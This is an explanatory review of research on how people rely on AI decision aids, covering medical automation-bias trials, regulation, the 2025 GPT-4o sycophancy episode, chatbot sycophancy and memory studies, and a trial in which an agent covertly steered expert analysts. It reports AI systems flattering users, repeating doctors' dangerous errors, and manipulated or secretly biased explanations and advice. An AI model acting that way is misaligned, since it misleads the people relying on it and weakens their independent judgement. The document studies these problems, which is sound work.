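The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one (0.44 and 0.55 in the fitted formula). Such averaging can reduce the typical error and still cause a wrong decision. For example, an expert who correctly estimates that a sample is 20% tumour and then sees the AI's estimate of 40% would end up near 29%, and would send the sample for testing even though it contains too little tumour.

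Seven per cent is a low rate partly because it counts all 560 assessments, including the many where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, experts must have given up a larger share of their correct judgements. But people who repeat an estimate after two weeks sometimes change their minds anyway. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals and 29 corrections may have had nothing to do with the advice.

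The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Nineteen correct judgements were overturned with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. They also gave the AI more weight under time pressure. With so few cases, the comparison of counts is weak evidence, and the comparison of errors is suggestive at best.

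Doctors with real patients may behave differently. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot called PreA in working clinics, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying its assessments. They tried to train a program to distinguish notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and it did little better than guessing. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant errors in PreA's assessments, so the result doesn't show whether doctors would have caught one.

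### A traffic light beside each recommendation

Doctors need to check some of an aid's recommendations to catch its mistakes, but checking all of them thoroughly would save no time. A useful signal would show doctors which ones to check. The effort of correcting a mistake also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when correcting them took extra work.

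Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a signal with 72 doctors trained in using AI. All of them diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also received a two-part *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. The first part told them how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to set their general expectations. The second gave each recommendation an accuracy score and a green, amber or red light, both based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

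The doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain can't be compared directly with the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the first trial, because the two trials used different models and different doctors.

The overall gain also doesn't show how the nudge worked. If it helped only with the three wrong recommendations, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. But it could also have given doctors more confidence in the correct recommendations, or made them reject some correct advice and still produced an overall gain. A hospital would want results for correct and wrong recommendations reported separately. Every doctor in the nudge group received both the general reminder and the lights, so the trial also can't show whether the reminder added anything to the lights.

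Planted errors may be unusually easy for the lights to catch. The researchers inserted mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, and three other models then rated the result. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, the other models may make it too, because they learned from much of the same text. Then all three could rate the wrong answer highly, and the doctor would see a green light beside it. The matching reports from two Patriot batteries may have had the same weakness. JamBayes avoided it by learning from its own past failures when its forecasts were likely to be wrong.

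The proportion of errors also matters, as it did for JamBayes's alerts. Suppose the lights turn red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 90% of the red lights are justified. If only 5% are wrong, which would be more typical of a good system, only 32% of the red lights are justified. Doctors might still check the recommendations marked red, as most people in Manzey's chemical-plant experiments did when checking was quick. But a trial in which half of the advice is wrong can't show whether doctors would keep checking after months of mostly false warnings.

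### Consulting the AI first or second

The order in which doctor and AI give their opinions could also affect how much each influences the other. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors with access to a standard language model did not diagnose significantly better than doctors without it, although the model alone did much better than either group.

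Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, designed a system to get more out of combining a doctor with an AI. Eric Horvitz, who had worked on Vista and JamBayes, was one of the senior researchers. The system was GPT-4 with a long set of written instructions. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the system then produced a table of every diagnosis either had suggested. For each one, the table showed whether it came from the doctor, the AI or both, and briefly gave the evidence for and against it. The doctor could then discuss the case with the system before giving a final answer.

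Seventy American doctors worked on up to six written cases in an hour. Of these, 27 saw the AI's list of diagnoses and next steps before forming their own. The other 43 first answered using only ordinary references, then saw the AI's answers and the table and could revise their own answers. Answering first is one of the cognitive forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues had tested on decisions about meals.

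| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| AI's list included all of the doctor's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI, and both groups scored higher than that with its help. The three-point difference between the two groups could have been due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for patients, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

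The AI scored 87% by itself. Doctors did not do measurably better or worse than that in either order, so the trial did not demonstrate complementary performance. The AI also made some answers worse. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over Goh's trial, which used the same cases and scoring, to how they designed the collaboration. That is plausible, but the doctors also differed, since only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial. The gain from 75% to 82% is also a before-and-after comparison of the same doctors, some of whom might have improved their answers on a second look without any AI.

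This AI was usually right, so doctors whom it influenced more would score higher whether or not they judged its advice well. The 8.9 points therefore don't show that doctors should see the AI's answer first. Its influence becomes a risk when the AI is wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study of August 2026 in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Both the public and the doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own.

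The doctors in that study otherwise resisted bad advice well. Their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong and gave a convincing explanation, whereas the public's accuracy fell by about 21%. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The best order may therefore depend on who is using the aid as well as how often it is right. An inexperienced doctor with a very accurate aid might score higher by seeing its answer first, but would struggle to notice its rare mistakes and might learn less from the case.

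### When the AI follows the doctor

A less obvious drawback of letting the doctor answer first is that the doctor's answers can influence the AI's, as the last two rows of the table show. The doctors pasted the case and their own answers into the system together. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's views, but it often failed to do so. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the list it was meant to produce independently contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses.

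Some overlap was to be expected, since a doctor and a good AI will often think of the same diseases. To allow for this, Everett and colleagues compared the same doctors' answers with lists the AI had produced for the same cases without seeing any doctor's opinion. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in only 3% of those lists. The AI's answers had clearly shifted towards the doctor's. The comparison used only 58 consultations on two of the six cases, and the researchers decided on it after noticing the pattern, but a difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

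This undermines the system's central table, because a diagnosis marked as coming from both doctor and AI looks as if two separate assessments support it. If the AI included the diagnosis because the doctor had, its agreement is not new evidence, but it may still make the doctor more confident. The radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own made a similar mistake, although their AI had not seen their answer.

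The problem varies greatly between models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 difficult published cases. The models diagnosed each case alone, then with notes from a simulated expert, and then with notes from a simulated doctor who had missed the correct diagnosis. They still had instructions to do their own analysis.

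Expert notes raised the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 points on average. Some of this was simple copying, because the correct diagnosis was in the notes. Misleading notes lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. For GPT-4o the drop was 29.8 points, while the versions of Gemini 3 Pro that spent more time reasoning showed no clear drop. (Newer models have since replaced all of these.)

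The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. The misleading notes included next steps that doctors had rated for potential harm to patients. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 attempts, and one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. Doctors can't rely on such an aid to catch their mistakes, because it is most likely to agree with a mistake when the doctor needs it questioned.

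Making a model harder to persuade only partly solves the problem. In another test, a simulated doctor argued with the model about its diagnosis. When the model was wrong and the doctor was right, GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time. When the model was right, it switched to a plausible wrong diagnosis 97.0% of the time. GPT-5, when given time to reason, accepted wrong arguments only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted correct ones only 26% to 28% of the time. GPT-5's agreement was therefore better evidence that the doctor was right, but it usually rejected correct arguments too.

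Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model how sure the doctor was could remove the harm from misleading notes. With such notes, GPT-5 without extra reasoning included the correct diagnosis 65.1% of the time, down from 75.5% when it worked alone. When the notes began with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", the loss disappeared, and the benefit of expert notes remained. This confidence signal goes from the doctor to the AI, the reverse of the traffic lights. It depends on doctors knowing when they are unsure, so a doctor who is confidently wrong would not send it.

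Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. With this filter, the models repeated 5.3% of the potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had suggested.

Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's opinion before entering the doctor's, at least with models that conform easily. This keeps the doctor's opinion from influencing the AI's, but it means the doctor may see the AI's answer before forming their own. A program could keep both opinions independent by giving the model only the case, storing its answer, and showing it only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. The model could then see the doctor's reasoning and write the comparison. Neither trial tested this, but it would only require changing what the program sends to the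 model and when.

### American guidance and European law

Regulators in the United States and Europe have addressed automation bias. A 2016 American law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and does not have to rely primarily on them.

In September 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on how it applied this law to clinical decision support software. It warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when a doctor has to decide urgently. Either feature could bring a product under device regulation. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation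 when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The guidance is not legally binding.

The exemption assumes that doctors who can review a recommendation will do so. The doctors in Qazi's first trial had training, reference works and an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The pathology results give some support to the FDA's concern about urgent decisions, because experts relied on the AI more when they had only ten seconds.

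Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of the risk of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. Vinas and colleagues write that the Act expects people to validate or reject what the AI produces, but the doctors in their study mostly failed to reject labels that the evidence contradicted.

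Article 14 does not specify how a maker should keep users aware of automation bias or how to measure whether it has succeeded. Under a lenient reading, a warning in the manual might be enough. The trials suggest a stricter test, in which the maker plants errors in the system's advice and reports how many the intended users catch.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. Under the original timetable, Article 14 would apply from August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to as late as August 2028. Makers of these devices do not yet have to comply under either timetable.

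## The GPT-4o update of 2025 and assistants that agree with their users

A chatbot that shifts its diagnosis towards the doctor's shows *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

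OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's shorter statement from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also aimed to make better use of newer data and of memory, the details ChatGPT keeps about each user. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together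 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not say how much each change contributed.

The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an *A/B test*, in which a small group of users tried it and the company compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B test liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

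The A/B test was badly suited to catching the model's flattery because it used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures. Training had just rewarded the model for earning those ratings, so a good result could have meant better answers or more flattery.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

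### The same forecast, used to help or to please

A user's thumbs-up depends partly on what they already believe and hope to hear. A model rewarded for approval therefore benefits from clues about its user's beliefs, just as Vista's proposed successor would have benefited from information about what a flight controller believed.

In an invented example, a manager tells an aid that they favour supplier A. A charges $100,000 for ten orders and B $110,000. The manager has overlooked the delivery records, which suggest that A will be late with three of the ten orders and B with one. Each late order costs $10,000 in lost production, so the full cost is $130,000 with A and $120,000 with B. The aid can truthfully lead with either A's likely late deliveries or its lower price, and its user model predicts how the manager will react to each.

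| The aid leads with | Chance the manager switches to B | Expected cost | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's late deliveries | 60% | $124,000 | 50% |
| A's lower price | 0% | $130,000 | 80% |

Both aids anticipate the manager's view, but only the one that aims for the lowest cost can correct it, because it mentions the late deliveries. The aid that aims for approval mentions the price, which gives the manager a reason to be pleased with a mistake. A more accurate model of the user would help either aid reach its goal.

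When training rewards both quality and approval, a small change in their weights can change which response scores higher. Suppose the response about late deliveries gets 0.9 for quality and the one about price gets 0.6, and training uses a weighted average of quality and approval. The response about late deliveries scores higher as long as approval has less than half the weight. If approval starts at 40% and two separate changes each add eight percentage points, that response stays ahead after either change alone. Together, the changes raise approval to 56%, and the agreeable response about price scores higher. This is one way that changes that look harmless individually could have the combined effect OpenAI described.

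The manager also rates the answer before any order is late, so the rating can't reflect the results of following the advice. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people eventually find out whether the advice was good, but a manager who never tries supplier B may not find out.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

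AI assistants already agreed with their users too readily before the April update, which made the problem worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on personal questions and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the versions tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released five months before the withdrawn update.

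One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. A second set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of the actions on which they took a clear position.

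That last condition excludes most answers to the second set from the main figures, because they were neutral or endorsed the action only by implication. Cheng and colleagues report that when they counted the answers in other ways, the models still endorsed actions much more often than people did.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or criticised them. All participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the differences in ratings between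 those who were supported and those who were criticised, on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

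People also trusted the supportive AI more. In the first and third experiments, they rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the imagined conflicts, they therefore put more trust in the AI whose judgement was worse by the Reddit users' standard. Any company that trains a model on users' ratings, or counts how many come back, has an incentive to make it agreeable.

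These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because none had a neutral group. In the live chats, the critical AI had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The criticism may have made some people less sure of themselves, and some may have disliked an AI that condemned them whatever they said. The live chats also covered ambiguous conflicts that no outsider had judged, so some participants may have been right to feel justified.

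Making the replies sound machine-like instead of warm did not help, as they had about the same effect on people's judgements. Labelling the replies as an AI's did not help either. People gave the labelled advice lower ratings, but it influenced them about as much as advice they believed a human had written. The effects were larger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

Sycophancy can be hard to spot because it doesn't always sound like praise. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. A model answered that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Participants in Cheng's live chats were about as likely to call the supportive AI objective as the critical one. But *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people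 asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy gave much higher scores to the highly sycophantic ones. People may recognise flattery when asked about it, but not think to look for it when they want advice.

### Memory and long conversations

An assistant that has more information about its user has more to agree with. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short profile of the student drawn from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest the person had done anything wrong.

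| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with conversations (points) | Change with profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For three of the models, a short profile of the student raised agreement far more than the conversations it was drawn from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the facts about the student. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Agreement rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and by nine for Gemini 2.5 Pro after these conversations.

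Knowledge of the user seemed to matter more for political topics. Two models explained possible government policies with and without access to a student's conversations, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. The conversations made no clear difference on average, but explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model could accurately describe those views. One would expect this if understanding users better makes it easier for a model to tell them what they already think, although the students had not asked for a neutral account and may have found a familiar framing helpful.

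*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) tested commercial memory services, which extract short notes from past conversations and give them to the model later. In invented conversations, a user expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or a principle that would excuse an immoral act. The model then answered a related question. The researchers measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it got right without any background.

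For GPT-5.2, the switching rate on moral questions was 5.7% when the model saw the whole conversation. It was 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2% when the model saw only the notes, depending on the service. On science and medicine it never exceeded 3.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate on moral questions rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with the worst service, called Mem0, and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, reached 69.8% with it. (Bensal and colleagues ran these tests in March 2026, and companies have since released newer models.)

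The notes largely caused this because they tended to record what the user had said and leave out the assistant's correction, so the model later saw the misconception without the reply. When the user had accepted the correction during the conversation, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The notes could also help when the user had been right and the model wrong, leading the model to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of moral questions and about 40% of scientific ones.

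Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies with Mem0:

| Remedy | Switching on moral questions | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that notes may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Include the assistant's replies when making notes | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replace the notes with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best, but the switching rate was still about twice as high as when the model read the original conversation. Including the assistant's replies made the model agree with users less, but it also made the record of what they thought less accurate, because the service often recorded the assistant's correction as something the user believed. An aid that used such a record to choose what to show might leave out a correction on the assumption that the user already knew it.

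Flattery in real conversations can be much more extreme. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots credited the user or their ideas with grand significance in 37.5% of messages. The study examined delusional spirals, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, and the logs alone can't show how far the flattery caused the delusions.

### Explanations chosen to steer people

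An aid can also steer people without flattering them. Li and Yin (2024) used a model of human behaviour to choose explanations that would lead people to a particular decision (*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*).

Li and Yin had participants judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. An AI gave a recommendation and showed how much each feature, such as age or occupation, supposedly contributed to it. Li and Yin used the responses of 272 people to train a program to predict what someone would decide after seeing a given case, recommendation and explanation. The program was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

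Next they chose the decision they wanted and searched for the explanation most likely to produce it. The recommendation stayed the same, and the explanation still had to support it overall. But the search did not use the AI that had made the recommendation, so the resulting numbers did not describe that AI's reasoning.

In one test aimed at improving decisions, Li and Yin combined the AI's recommendation with a person's independent judgement to estimate the right answer, then steered people towards it. Accuracy improved in three of the four tasks compared with standard explanations. It did not improve in the fourth task, which involved toxic text and in which people were already right more than 80% of the time.

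In another test, the explanations were designed to steer people towards prejudiced predictions, either that men had high incomes and women had low ones, or that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In three of the four tasks, people's errors became more unequal between groups on at least one of two measures. The evidence was weaker in the fourth.

Participants rated the manipulated explanations as no less useful, transparent or trustworthy than standard ones, whichever goal the manipulation served. The researchers did not report asking participants whether they thought the explanations had been altered, but the ratings suggest that few suspected it. Most of the contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment also predicted the user's answer and argued against it. But those explanations came from the model that chose the recommendation, so a user who checked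 them would have learned something true about the reasons for the recommendation. Li and Yin's method produced explanations that were misleading about the AI even when they were helpful.

### Consent to having one's beliefs inferred

Li and Yin warn that organisations need to protect records of how people respond to AI, because others could use them to build models like Li and Yin's. The records need not be large, since Li and Yin used responses from only 42 to 80 people for each task.

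Ordinary conversations can also reveal things people did not mean to disclose. The students in Jain's study used the chatbot for tasks such as writing, coursework and coding. When the researchers asked two models to guess the students' politics from these conversations, GPT-4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. The students had agreed to take part in research and could delete messages, which six did. People who use a commercial assistant for work may have agreed to let it remember their projects without expecting it to infer their politics.

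Consent is even harder in a workplace, where employees may have to use the aid. A user model that records which facts a doctor tends to overlook could improve the next display, but a hospital could also use it to judge the doctor's performance. Doctors who expected this might hide their uncertainty, which would give the aid worse information about when they needed help.

Jain and colleagues suggest displaying the user's profile at the top of the conversation, showing which details shaped each answer, and letting people limit how much the assistant personalises. They did not test these ideas. Besides its privacy benefit, showing the profile would mean a user could correct a false entry before the assistant relied on it.

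### Adapting to a user's views without adopting them

An assistant that ignored what its users thought would be hard to learn from. In a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that strangers' verdicts on Reddit may be the wrong standard for Cheng's study to use, because people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *CONSEQUENCES OF A.I. SYCOPHANCY*). Meng also warned that less sycophantic assistants might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human standard fits every role an assistant plays. They defended the comparison with disinterested strangers, arguing that people often treat AI as a neutral source.

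It helps to separate how a decision aid presents its advice from what it recommends. With a manager who prefers A, the aid in the supplier example could first agree that A is cheaper, then explain why A's late deliveries outweigh the saving. With a manager who already prefers B, it could start with A's lower price, the strongest point against B, and still recommend B. Both managers would get the same recommendation, along with the point each had overlooked.

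Sometimes the recommendation should change as well. If the manager has enough parts in storage to cover any delay, late deliveries cost nothing and A is the better choice. The manager may also prefer A because they have information the aid lacks, so the aid should ask. But without a new fact or a different goal, the manager's preference for A is weak evidence about which supplier costs less.

Jain and colleagues propose a check that fits this distinction, in which the model compares its answer with the one it would give without any background on the user. If the answers differ, the aid could show both, along with the detail that changed its answer. If that detail was "you have six weeks of stock", a manager could judge whether it was a good reason. If it was only "you prefer supplier A", the manager would know to look again at the delivery records.

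## A trial of expert analysts working with an AI agent

Sycophancy moves an assistant's answer towards what its user thinks. In October 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial of influence in the opposite direction, from an AI agent to the expert using it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to analyse a dataset and recommend a policy while working with an *agent*, a language model that can write and run code by itself. For each important decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the four decisions about analysis methods, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

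Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption behind the trial, that when experts hand work to an agent, the agent does the coding and arithmetic while the experts still decide what to measure and how to interpret it.

### Four choices with no wrong answer

The analysts advised Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. About 40% of the members had enrolled. The board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise to stop it, but did not say what it meant by productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions this left to each analyst:

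| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the two groups directly, adjusting for known differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |
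| Recommendation | Extend the service | Stop it |

Each of the first four decisions could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points. In an invented example, the advice raises yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs per hectare by 5%. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 1% (1.06 / 1.05 ≈ 1.01). The service passes the board's test on yield per hectare but fails it on yield per unit of cost, so two analysts can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

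The agent was Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, describes the agent's hidden instructions, which were to take a specified side on each decision, but also to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other side. No analyst suspected that anyone had set the agent's preferences.

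### Measuring influence with a coin flip

The usual measures of reliance, RAIR and RSR, don't work for this task because they sort disagreements by whether the person or the aid was right, and here both could be. Counting how often analysts agree with the agent doesn't measure reliance either, because an analyst who agrees may have already preferred that option.

Because a coin flip decides which measure the agent favours, the analysts' own preferences don't affect how often they would match it by chance. Suppose 90% of analysts prefer yield per hectare and ignore the agent. The agent favours that measure for half of them and the alternative for the other half, so they match it in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of cases. A rate well above 50% therefore has to come from the agent's influence.

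Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's main estimate is that the agent's leaning changed the probability that an analyst chose a given option by 72 percentage points, the difference between the 86% of choices that matched the agent's leaning and the 14% that didn't (p < 0.001). If nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option whichever way the agent leaned, and half of those choices matched its leaning by chance.

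Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed (p < 0.001). When it disagreed, 60% switched. This estimate is probably based on far fewer decisions than the 86% figure, because the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions.

A separate coin flip decided which way the agent leaned on the final recommendation. Its leaning moved analysts' recommendations by 17 points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). It also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this too could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

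The agent could still have influenced the recommendation through the analysts' four earlier choices, which produced an estimate they could compare with the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% is a rough figure because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict.

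The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Early registration stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the result they like, and this trial shows how much such choices can matter. The late registration could hardly explain an effect of 72 points, but it is a stronger reason to be careful with the smaller effects.

The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts were new to farming. Nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis.

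### The eleven who worked without the agent

Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Those percentages would correspond to six out of 11 and three out of 50. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the agent may not account for all of it. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the 11 had chosen to work without AI. They may have been less skilled, or less interested in doing the job well, than those who chose to use it. The group is also too small to show what the other 50 would have decided by themselves.

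The comparison makes it harder to treat the 86% as pure loss, because an analyst who accepts the agent's choice between two sound methods and avoids a coding error may well give the board a better report. Everyone in the coin-flip comparison had an agent, so its results don't depend on these 11 people.

### Persuaded, or going along

One fairly benign reading of the trial is that the agent made honest arguments for reasonable options, and the analysts found them convincing, as they might have found a well-informed colleague's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they had been paying attention.

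Analysts who had gone along with the agent would also be likely to repeat its arguments. Anyone who has to defend a choice they barely considered will use the reasons they have heard, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. On 39% of the decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. That looks more like deference, although an analyst with limited time could reasonably decide not to deliberate between two acceptable methods.

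A further group, whose agent stated a preference without giving reasons, could separate the two readings. If nearly as many analysts followed that agent, the arguments had little effect. Without such a group, Herdagdelen and colleagues leave the question open, and I suspect both things happened. The difference matters little to the cooperative, because analysts who accepted the first good argument they heard would probably have accepted the opposite one if the coin had landed the other way.

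Unsound advice can also have this effect. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in the journal *PNAS* with 233 people who faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. Two versions of an AI adviser secretly promoted an inferior option, which multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of people still called these advisers helpful. The researchers could say that the advice had made people's preferences worse, but nobody can say that of the Greenfields analysts.

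Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far analysts followed the agent, though 50 people are too few to rule out moderate differences. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which Qianou Ma and colleagues observed 20 professionals taking a data-science hiring test with an agent, found that experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid work. The findings are compatible because scrutiny finds errors, and the agent's preferred options in the Greenfields task weren't errors, so a reviewer checking the analysis for mistakes would have passed them.

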